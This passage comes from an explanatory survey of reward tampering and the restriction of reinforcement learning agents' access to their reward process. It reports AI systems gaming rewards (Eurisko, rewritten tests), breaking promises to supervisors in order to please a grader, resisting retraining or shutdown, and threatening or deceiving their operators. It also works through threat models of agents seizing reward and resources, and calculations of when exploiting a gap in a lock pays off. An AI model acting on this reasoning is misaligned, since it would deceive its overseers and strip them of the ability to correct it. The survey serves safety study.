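| γ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Average | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Neither learner changes its preference. When the small reward is immediate, the impatient learner's preference determines the choice. Ten steps earlier, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient learner, so the patient learner's preference determines it. An agent that acts on the average of their values will therefore accept a loss to remove the small reward in advance, but will take that reward if it is still available when it becomes immediate.

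Kurth-Nelson and Redish interpret their model in two ways. In the first, the parallel learners all belong to a single habit system, and the agent learns to precommit through reinforcement alone, without any awareness of a future lapse. In the second, the learners represent separate brain systems, such as a deliberative one that predicts the lapse and a reflexive one that causes it. They leave open how much insight precommitment needs. If the first interpretation is right, a programmer would not have to give an agent any model of itself for it to precommit.

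The model predicts that precommitment should be more common when the later reward is much larger and much later. It should also be strongest in the most impulsive agents, provided enough time separates the commitment from the temptation, while patient agents should hardly care about it. Crockett and colleagues found that impulsive men gained most from precommitment, which fits this prediction, allowing for the flaw in their calculation. The model also predicts that two people whose choices fit almost the same hyperbola can differ in whether they would bind themselves at all, because this depends on how they discount distant rewards. An engineer who wanted an agent to precommit would therefore need to control the shape of its discounting quite precisely.

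µAgents may not be the only algorithm that works. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, report that one of the three failed models also precommits after a small change, though they had not published the simulations. They then compared the two approaches on 25 people, mostly students, who chose between an immediate sum and three later payments of $1,000, all hypothetical. A formula equivalent to µAgents generally fitted their choices better. That is some support for it as a description of people, but says little about which version an engineer should use.

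Fedus and colleagues applied hyperbolic discounting to deep reinforcement learning. Their network learns values for many discount factors at once and combines them to approximate hyperbolic discounting. They also found that learning the extra values often improved a strong game-playing agent, whether or not it discounted hyperbolically. Better performance therefore gives designers a reason to train agents on several time horizons, but an agent's preferences can reverse only if it acts on the combined values.

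Even a multi-rate agent would restrict its own access to its reward signal only if tampering gave it a smaller but earlier reward than leaving the signal alone. Suppose tampering yields 2 immediately, but the operators notice and shut the agent down before it can earn 4 for finished work. The agent could then learn to remove its own write access in advance. If nobody notices and tampering yields the maximum reward indefinitely, tampering is the better option however far ahead the agent decides.

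### Naive and sophisticated planners

An agent that plans ahead, instead of learning by trial and error, also has to predict what it will do later. Economists call a present-biased planner naive if it expects to lose the bias later, and sophisticated if it expects to keep it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) compares the two in a model where the planner multiplies immediate costs and rewards by a factor b greater than 1 and leaves later ones unchanged.

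Suppose b = 2, so a planner counts immediate effort double, and a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, the naive planner counts doing the report now as 2 and expects to do it on Friday for 1.5, so it waits. On Friday, it counts doing the report now as 3 and doing it on Saturday as 2.25, so it waits again and ends up doing it on the day that takes the most effort. The sophisticated planner foresees the second delay, so on Thursday it compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday and does the report immediately.

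Foresight can also lower the reward a planner gets. Suppose a planner with b = 2 passes through five stages that offer rewards of 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03, and can take only one. At the fourth stage, 6.86 feels like 13.72, so the planner would take it instead of waiting for 13.03. A sophisticated planner foresees this at the third stage, so it would take 3.61, which feels like 7.22, instead of waiting for 6.86. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so it takes 1 at the first. A naive planner expects to wait for the last reward until it reaches the fourth stage, where it takes 6.86. The sophisticated planner's loss grows exponentially with the number of stages.

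Removing one option fixes this. If the planner cannot stop at the fourth stage, it will continue to the fifth. Because it knows this in advance, it will pass up each earlier reward and collect 13.03 instead of 1. At the first stage, it values the immediate reward at only 2, so it would choose to delete the option to stop at the fourth stage if it could.

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the result to any planning problem that can be drawn as a network without loops. For a network of n states and any k above 2, some set of deletions, covering at most a fraction 2/k of the connections, guarantees the sophisticated planner at least 1/nᵏ of the best possible reward. That guarantee is weak in absolute terms, but it replaces an exponential loss with one that grows only as a power of n. The theorem doesn't establish that a biased planner would choose those deletions.

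A planner also has to judge its own bias well. When the task is to minimise costs, a planner that overestimates its bias as b′ incurs at most b′ times the lowest possible cost. One that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive planner, whose costs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A fully naive planner would never restrict itself, because it doesn't expect to lapse. Temporal difference learners can avoid this mistake without a model of their own behaviour, because the values they store reflect what they actually did next.

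### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

So far we have assumed that the agent compares options by the reward it expects from them, but researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) treat reward as a reinforcement learning agent's goal and say that the agent selects the actions it expects to bring higher rewards. They argue that an agent capable enough to take control of its rewards would have an incentive to secure as much reward as possible and to stop people from interfering. They extend this concern to any agent that plans over long periods, and argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable one. They propose forbidding developers to build such agents.

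The psychologist Jonathan Baron replied in *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) that this misdescribes reinforcement. A learner has a set of possible responses to each situation, and a reward need only be an increase in the probability of the response that came before it. The learner doesn't have to value reward or seek it. Baron writes that engineers could build a system that did, but it would be no better at its task and might be worse, since other sources of reward could distract it.

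Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in 2022. In his view, reward explains how an agent came to have its goals but is not the goal. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training updates strengthen whatever processing led it to do so, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. The updates strengthen processing about reward only if it was already guiding the robot's actions.

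Whether reward is the optimization target may depend on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on an online forum, reports the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. The objection is clearly right for a program that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, but less clearly right for a network trained only by strengthening or weakening its past actions.

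Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that agents usually won't want the reward signal for its own sake, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. Suppose an agent earns reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed and may try to seize it, even if it has no interest in the wire behind the wall. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards would produce an AI that would secretly copy itself out of the laboratory and gather power if it could get away with it. Access restrictions would then have to cover the signal, the button and anything else that reliably accompanies reward.

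Language models complicate Turner's argument because they have read about reward and about graders, the automated processes that score their outputs, before reinforcement learning begins. Training may therefore have reward-related processing to strengthen from the start. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then received a task that it could finish only with a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use that tool.

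The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 late in training. This trend was weaker on some of the other tests.

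These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Baron's account, in which a model responds only to its immediate situation. They do not show that the model seeks reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means of protecting some other aim. Their experiment also gave the model no opportunity to take over the grader, which is different from following the grader's preferences. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that if reward-seekers are plausible, several related motives should be taken just as seriously, and that these motives carry different risks.

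### How long a restriction must last

If reward only strengthens the behaviour it follows, access matters most during training. Suppose an agent tries to tamper with probability p and otherwise works honestly. Under a standard policy gradient update, which adjusts the policy in the direction that raises average reward, the log-odds of tampering change on average by:

αp(1 − p)(r_T − r_H)

Here α is the learning rate, r_T is the average reward for trying to tamper and r_H is the average reward for honest work. If the agent never tries to tamper, p stays at 0. If a lock blocks every attempt, r_T falls below r_H and each attempt makes the next less likely.

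An imperfect lock can still make tampering die out. If successful tampering earns 1 and a blocked attempt earns nothing, r_T is the share of attempts that succeed. Tampering then dies out if the lock stops more than half of the attempts when honest work earns 0.5 on average, or more than 95% when honest work earns 0.05. Hard tasks, where honest work earns less, therefore need tighter locks. This fits Wu and Tang's observation that their models went back to rewriting tests when honest solving earned little.

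The formula also gives a rough estimate of how quickly tampering grows during a lapse. If the lock is off, α = 1 and honest work earns 0.5, an agent that tampers 1% of the time needs about 220 average updates to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 2,000. A brief lapse therefore does little harm while tampering is rare, at least in this simple model with a single decision.

Once training ends, reward no longer changes the agent, so on this view designers could relax the lock without creating a new habit. Wu and Tang's models that had trained with the tests locked tampered at low rates, which is consistent with this view. But a lock on one file doesn't stop a model from learning a general habit elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues measured a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average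 of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

If reward is the agent's goal, the restriction has to hold for as long as the agent runs, including after training. The agent would tamper at the first opportunity, even if tampering had never been rewarded before. If the chance of a gap appearing is one in a thousand at each step, the probability of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 37%. A capable agent would also look for gaps instead of waiting for them. The absence of tampering during training would be weak evidence that the agent won't tamper later, since an agent that wants reward but has no way to tamper behaves much like one that doesn't want to tamper.

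Both views apply to agents that never stop learning. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an online essay on what researchers mean by an agent's goal, distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the measure of success by which it learns to pursue them. A model with a training cut-off keeps pursuing those states after it stops learning, while a continual learner, such as a person, learns and pursues them at the same time. A single successful act of tampering can start a habit in a continual learner at any time, so the restriction has to be permanent even if the agent does not value reward itself.

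### Restricting oneself to keep one's goals

Turner's side of the dispute also gives an agent a reason to restrict itself even if its preferences never reverse. Suppose a robot has come to care about clearing rubbish and understands how its training works. It can predict that pressing its reward button would strengthen button-pressing, and that it would then clear less rubbish. Because it currently cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone or even put it out of reach. People avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. The argument resembles current-RF optimization, except that the agent acquires this attitude through training rather than having it built in by a designer.

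To resist pressing the button, the robot must have acquired goals other than reward and must foresee the effect of the resulting update. Early in training, it meets neither condition. If it presses the button by accident while exploring, the reward will strengthen pressing before the robot has formed any goal that would lead it to stop. Designers would therefore have to keep the button away from it at first, and could rely on its own restraint only later, if at all.

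The same foresight can give the robot a motive to resist correction. Suppose it has learned to value an empty floor, and its developers want to retrain it because it throws away things that people still need. Retraining would change its goals, and the result would be worse by its present goals. Let U₀ be the value it puts on a future in which its goals stay as they are, and U₁ the value it puts on a future in which they change. It has a motive to prevent the change whenever U₀ − U₁ exceeds what it would lose by preventing it. This condition applies whether the change comes from a stray reward button or from the people responsible for the robot. In tests mentioned on the blog of the behaviour analysts' association ABAI, AI systems have sometimes refused commands to shut down.

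An agent may also seek reward temporarily to protect its goals. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that satisfies its grader so that training will leave it unchanged. Such a model would have no reason to tamper with its reward signal while its developers were watching, and locking the signal would not change its aims.

Who controls the restriction matters as much as how strong it is, because an agent that can close off its own reward process can also lock out its developers, even when they need to correct a mistake in its goals. Developers can avoid this by keeping write access for themselves and denying it to the agent, but they must then build a barrier that the agent cannot get past.

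## Theory of keeping the reward process out of the agent's reach

The more an agent gains by getting past a barrier, the stronger the barrier must be. Africa and Ting prove that tampering beats honest work in the extreme case, where there is no barrier.

### What a lock takes away

The proof assumes that tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1, that honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and that the agent can tamper in every state. Africa and Ting count an action as honest work if it affects what the reward process observes only by changing the state of the world. By this definition, a robot is doing honest work when it picks up a cup but not when it blocks the camera.

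With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.7, tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Working honestly once and then tampering forever is worth at most 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7, so a single honest step lowers the agent's return by at least 0.3. An agent that works honestly forever gets at most 7.

Restricting access removes one of the three conditions, that the agent can tamper in every state. The other two can be addressed separately. An agent that can earn the full reward of 1 by doing its task gains nothing by tampering, and an agent using current-RF optimization, the design that Everitt and colleagues favour, does not count reward from a rewritten reward function as a gain.

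Blocking access in most states may not be enough. Suppose the agent can tamper from only one place, and getting there takes k steps without reward. With γ = 0.9, the trip has a value of 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which is more than the 7 from staying away if k is at most 3. With γ = 0.99, the trip has the higher value if k is at most 35.

Locks can also fail. Suppose an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability q, and a success lasts forever. If the agent loses only that step's reward when it fails, then at γ = 0.9 an attempt is worth 10q + 6.3(1 − q), where 10 is the value of success and 6.3 is the value of returning to honest work one step late. Uninterrupted honest work is worth 7, so the agent gains by trying if q is above 19%. If operators shut the agent down after a failure, an attempt is worth only 10q, and the agent gains only if q is above 70%.

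| Discount factor | Honest work forever | Tampering forever | Attempt pays if failure costs one step | Attempt pays if failure means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | q above 19% | q above 70% |
| 0.99 | 70 | 100 | q above 2.3% | q above 70% |
| 0.999 | 700 | 1,000 | q above 0.23% | q above 70% |

An agent that values the distant future will try to exploit gaps in a lock on its reward process, even gaps that are very unlikely to work, if failure does it little harm. The lock therefore deters such an agent far better when someone notices failed attempts and acts on them. This assumes that the agent plans ahead and knows its chances of success.

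### Rival explanations of the reward

The proof also assumes that tampering increases reward, but a planning agent will tamper for this reason only if it believes that too. Before leading the 2024 proposal to forbid some advanced agents, Michael Cohen examined how an agent might come to this belief. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives.

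Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want, so any remaining problem must come from the way the number reaches the agent.

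The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. The intended explanation is that the reward is the number on the box, so the way to raise it is to improve the world. The other is that the reward is whatever number the camera records. The two explanations predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, so an agent that starts out giving the camera explanation a probability of 10% will still give it 10% after a million rewards.

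The agent could test the two explanations by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box explanation predicts that the reward will still depend on the box, and the camera explanation predicts a reward of 1. The reward travels through the camera, so the agent receives 1, which refutes the box explanation. The same would happen if the agent intervened at any later point in the chain, such as the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is for the reward itself to be sent.

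The agent can decide whether to try the paper using the same calculation as for an unreliable lock, with q replaced by the probability it assigns to the camera explanation. If a wrong guess loses the agent one step of honest work, the test is worthwhile at γ = 0.99 when that probability is above 2.3%.

### Six assumptions and their weak points

The argument needs six assumptions. The first is that the agent can think up explanations of its surroundings, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person can. Few critics doubt this of an advanced agent, but those who share Turner's view deny that this ability makes reward the agent's goal. A defender can answer that the argument applies to any agent that revises its idea of success to fit the rewards it receives and then pursues success, whatever its deeper reasons. The disagreement is therefore about whether a trained agent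 keeps learning what its goal is, or already has a goal and learns only how to reach it.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts rationally on that assessment. This assumption fits a planner that experiments because the information is worth having. It is a worse fit for a network that repeats whatever behavior training has strengthened, although such a network can still discover tampering by accident.

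The next assumption is that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation of its reward that its designers intended. A language model might have such a bias, because its training data includes a lot of text about what people mean by their instructions. Grading errors are evidence against the intended explanation, since whenever a grader passes a wrong answer, the reward fits the explanation that refers to the grader and contradicts the one that refers to the task.

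The test also has to sacrifice little reward, whichever explanation is true. An agent normally loses almost no reward by holding up a piece of paper, but under close supervision it might lose all its future reward. In that case, it would need to be at least 70% confident before trying.

The two remaining assumptions concern power. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out. This is the weakest of the six assumptions, since the lack of an impossibility proof is poor evidence that something is possible. It is also the one that restricting access targets most directly. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption doesn't hold for an AI with only restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available.

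The other holds that an advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. Towards AI compares the human situation to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players. But Go starts from an even position, whereas developers decide what an agent starts with. Even a perfect chess player loses from a bad enough position, so a barrier can work by making the game unwinnable for the agent.

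If all six assumptions hold, the agent takes control of its reward and then has a use for almost unlimited resources, because each extra precaution slightly lowers the chance of losing that control. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, the three researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. This conclusion is strong given that most of the assumptions contain the word "likely" or "probably". Six independent assumptions that are each 90% likely would all be true only 53% of the time. Showing that one of them is false would defeat this argument, but it would not show that the agent is safe.

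### Locked graders

Programmers were protecting reward functions from their own programs decades before anyone trained language models. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for interesting discoveries in many fields and could revise its own rules and goals. He would leave it running overnight and often find it inactive in the morning. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making a discovery, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another rule that arose in Eurisko searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating because it seemed to have contributed to every success.

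Lenat responded by separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. This separation works if it protects everything that the reward depends on. The second case shows how easily designers can protect too little. That rule altered only the record of which rules deserved credit, so protecting the scoring formula alone would not have stopped it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, recounts both cases in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a 2014 survey of protections. He compares a locked reward function to human biology, since people cannot directly edit their neurons or DNA. They can still choose new goals and take drugs, so the biological lock protects the mechanism but not its inputs.

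He expects hiding, encrypting or hardwiring the reward function to work for agents below human level but to backfire for superintelligent ones, for three reasons. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one. It is likely to break the security or get someone else to do so. And if it realises that its designers deliberately limited its access, it may try to influence them by any means necessary. These are predictions about machines that did not exist, and he offers no experimental support. They still identify a real drawback of restricting access, which is that an agent with a motive to get around the restriction also has a motive to manipulate the people who control it.

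The other protections in the survey are mostly weaker forms of the lock. A system could let the agent edit its reward function, then restore the original after a fixed time. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could keep making new edits. If the function resets every 100 steps and a new edit takes one step, the agent would still collect the maximum on 99 steps out of 100. Designers could instead give the agent a revulsion towards editing its reward function, but he expects this to have much the same faults as a lock.

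Yampolskiy also considers external controls, such as the laws, surveillance and social disapproval that restrain people who might otherwise gamble or abuse drugs. He doubts that rules would restrain machines as well, but thinks a network of connected machines might police its members, since those not receiving the extra reward could detect and correct the one that was. This depends on the other machines having no share in the reward. Competition could also restrain machines, because those that spend their time inflating their rewards would lose resources to those that don't. It would fail if one superintelligent system had no rivals.

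### Hiding how the reward is computed

A designer could also try to stop the agent from learning how its reward works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggests this as a research idea and calls it adversarial blinding. In the usual form of the technique, a second network is trained to predict some fact about the grader from the agent's internal activations, and the agent is trained to do its task well while making that prediction fail. An agent with no usable information about its grader would find it hard to plan an attack on the grader.

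The quantity that blinding tries to reduce is mutual information:

I(Z; G) = H(G) − H(G | Z)

Here G is the fact about the grader, Z is the agent's internal state, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If knowing Z does not reduce uncertainty about G, their mutual information is zero and the blinding is complete.

If an agent could learn nothing about what the grader rewards, the reward would be useless. Suppose a grader prefers either short answers or long ones, and the designers want the agent to learn which. An agent that learns this will write short answers under one grader and long answers under the other, so its internal state must carry information about the grader. If the rewards were the same under both graders, the agent could not learn from them which length to write.

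An agent can quickly accumulate information about how it is graded. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. Singling out one grading rule from about a million equally likely ones takes 20 bits, so 20 well-chosen attempts could be enough. Wu and Tang's models, trained for 200 steps with sixteen scored responses to each prompt, received at least 3,200 rewards. Real graders are more complicated than a list of rules, and an agent seldom chooses its attempts that well, but designers should still expect an agent to learn something about what earns reward during long training.

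Other facts about the grader are easier to hide. If two graders give every response the same score, an agent can't tell them apart from rewards alone, even if only one runs on the agent's own machine. Rewards from honest work therefore don't reveal where the scoring program runs or how it stores the result. An agent could still find this out by exploring its surroundings, and a language model may have read about common grading software before reinforcement learning began.

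Blinding also gives little protection against trial and error. Wu and Tang's models could produce print statements by chance and have them reinforced by the reward, whether or not the models understood the test function. Blinding is most useful against an agent that would have to plan its tampering, and it must withstand that agent's attempts to learn what is hidden.

### Rewards the model never sees

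In much language-model training, the model cannot read its reward, because the training program uses the reward only to scale the update after the model has finished writing. Hiding the reward from the model would therefore change nothing.

Changing the reward would change the training update, so write access to the grader matters more here than read access to the score. Influence over the grader's inputs matters for the same reason. Read access still matters if it exposes the expected answers.

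Africa and Ting describe an arrangement without this restriction. The model writes a response y and a grade g between 0 and 1, and the training program uses g as the reward. The model can then earn the maximum reward by writing any text and grading it 1, so all three conditions of their proof hold unless its honest answers are already perfect. They tested this on two small models.

One remedy is to take the reward from an outside grader and ignore the model's own grade. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or use its answers as future training data.

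### A sealed room

The most thorough restriction in the theoretical literature seals the whole reward process in a room with the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a disconnected computer. The agent prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has no other connection to the world, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed.

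The agent works in episodes of a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to leave the room, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent earns 0 for every remaining step. If 40 steps remained and each would have earned 0.7, the agent would lose 28 points. Any plan to gain power outside the room can therefore take effect only after the episode's last reward, too late to earn the agent anything. The agent may still want power inside the room, and the lost reward gives it a reason to keep the operator there.

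Both the room and the short horizon are necessary. An agent that cared about later episodes could use the operator to raise its future rewards. Even an agent that cared only about the current episode could reach its reward process before the episode ended if it had an internet connection.

The argument has a gap because the agent has to learn how its surroundings work. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and an operator who has left the room might unknowingly start something that later alters the cell. The agent could believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number the cell finally holds. Both beliefs fit the past equally well if nobody has ever altered the memory, but the second would give the agent a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram showing no such incentive doesn't guarantee that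 the agent will lack one, because the agent acts on its own model of the causes.

They deal with this by giving the agent the kind of bias that the 2022 argument assumes is absent. The agent chooses among possible models of the world, and its initial confidence in each one includes a factor of βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1 and l is the number of memory cells the model needs to predict the events of an episode. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts about a million times less likely. A model of the room alone can leave the outside world fixed until the episode ends. A model in which rewards depend on outside events must also track those events, which should take more memory.

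Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on any outside event caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that designers can bring the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

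The memory assumption is plausible but has little evidence. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They describe this only as a proof of concept. A smaller β also makes the agent slower to accept an accurate model when a less accurate one uses less memory, so the protection may delay learning.

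The theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", so it doesn't cover the period before the agent settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. A human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in some episodes, could demonstrate this repeatedly. They admit that this part of their argument is informal.

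The mentor also helps the agent perform well. The agent is more likely to hand an episode over to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so, and the probability of a handover falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will in the limit earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the agent's possible models include the true one. But the agent would have to consider a vast number of models of the entire world, which no computer could do. The sealed room can therefore in principle remove a capable agent's motive to seek power outside, but it is not known whether anyone can build a usable version.

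### What restriction costs

BoMAI can only give advice. It cannot run a laboratory, browse the internet or negotiate with anyone, and an operator has to sit with it unless an automatic grader can score the task. The operator must also give the reward before anyone outside has tried the agent's suggestion, so isolating the agent keeps the best evidence of success from affecting the reward. If the agent proposes a treatment for a disease, its reward depends on how good the treatment looks to the operator in the room. The operator can return with the results of a trial, but they come too late to change the reward for that proposal.

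Less extreme restrictions have similar drawbacks. A programming agent works better if it can run tests and see why they failed, but those tests may be part of its reward process. Hiding what the tests check would also hide information about what the program should do. A program like Eurisko is designed to revise its own rules, so locking any of them defeats part of its purpose.

Africa and Ting note that developers increasingly rely on models to criticise and score their own answers, which gives the models potential control over their reward. Keeping the grader separate means paying for people or another model to do this work. Another model is cheaper than people, but the agent can also influence it, because it reads what the agent writes.

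### The people inside the reward process

In the sealed room, the agent's answers go only to the operator who enters its rewards, so restricting access cannot stop the agent from influencing that operator. The agent therefore has an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct answers earn more reward only to the extent that the operator can recognise them. Keeping the score on a separate computer would not help, because a convinced operator would enter an inflated score in good faith.

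Schools have the same difficulty with grades. A student who cannot break into the computer that stores them can still try to bribe the teacher. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, who wrote that teachers "became collaborators in the cheating" when their salaries depended on their pupils' test results. An agent's human graders could also benefit from high scores, for instance if their employer wanted to release the agent soon.

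Cohen and colleagues consider deception in the sealed room inconvenient but not catastrophic, because the operators can discover a faulty answer and try again. They suggest that the operators could return with what they had learned, ask the agent for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. Each round should make the operators better at judging the next. This works only if they discover the faulty answers, which may be hard when an answer fails rarely or only after many years.

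Cohen and colleagues take threats more seriously. The agent could demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage in the outside world, and it would have no reason to call the damage off, since it doesn't care what happens there. But it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing. They therefore doubt that the agent could make a credible threat. Their answer depends on the operator recognising the threat and staying calm. An operator whom the agent has misled may carry out its plan unknowingly.

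## Theory of removing the motive to tamper

Designers can change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by tampering, instead of building a barrier around the reward process. Skinner's dieter does something similar when he eats a light meal before a dinner, so that the food there is still within reach but tempts him less. Everitt and colleagues describe several such designs in their paper separating observed from intended reward, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021.

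### Rocks and diamonds

They illustrate each design with an agent on a small grid that pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the reward at each step is:

Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Each θ is a setting of either +1 or −1. The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the settings start reversed. A user on one square corrects both settings when the agent passes. Two other squares each flip one setting whenever the agent steps on them. The user stands on the direct route from the agent's starting square to the objects, but the agent can walk around the user. The designers assume that the agent will neither do this nor step on the two squares, so doing either counts as tampering.

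A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the reward given by the function in force at each step. If the goal area has room for all three objects, the agent gets the most reward per step by stepping on the diamond square, which makes both settings +1, and then pushing everything into the goal area. It then observes a reward of 3 per step, although the intended reward is −1. Gathering only the rocks would give 2 per step. If tampering and fetching the diamond take d of the n steps in which the rocks would have produced reward, the agent gets 3(n − d) instead of 2n. It therefore gains by tampering whenever n is more than 3d, which favours tampering in long episodes.

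### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, while designing the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. He had the program judge imagined futures by its current reward function, which is current-RF optimization. At step k the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Replacing the reward function with one that always returns the maximum no longer looks attractive, because the current function scores the result.

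The agent's preferences still change if its reward function changes. It might spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, or TI, and describe two kinds of agent. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions.

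The table gives the reward per step that each agent expects from three plans at the start, once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond setting, then gather everything | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

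The TI-considering agent has no incentive to flip the setting, because doing so would lead it to add a diamond later, which its current reward function penalizes. It avoids the user for the same reason and gathers rocks. Because the reward function it protects is wrong, this behavior is worse under the intended function than the tampering agent's.

The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather two rocks whichever plan it follows, so it takes the shortest route. That route passes the user, who corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers the diamond as intended. But the agent did not seek the correction, and if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have kept gathering rocks instead of going there. It would also have walked over one of the two setting squares if that had been on its way.

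Designers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about accidents to the reward function or about an agent that won't let them change it. They may make this choice unknowingly when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, are TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may be TI-ignoring.

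These conclusions also depend on assumptions about the reward function. It must affect the world only through the agent's actions, because if other parties can read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must score only the state of the world, not its own settings. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

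### Agents that rewrite their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already compared agents that can change their goals directly. In their example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a command that sets its utility function, the measure of success it maximises, to 1 in every situation. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.5 per step under the original utility function, γ is 0.9, and an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0 under it.

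| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 5 | 0.5 |

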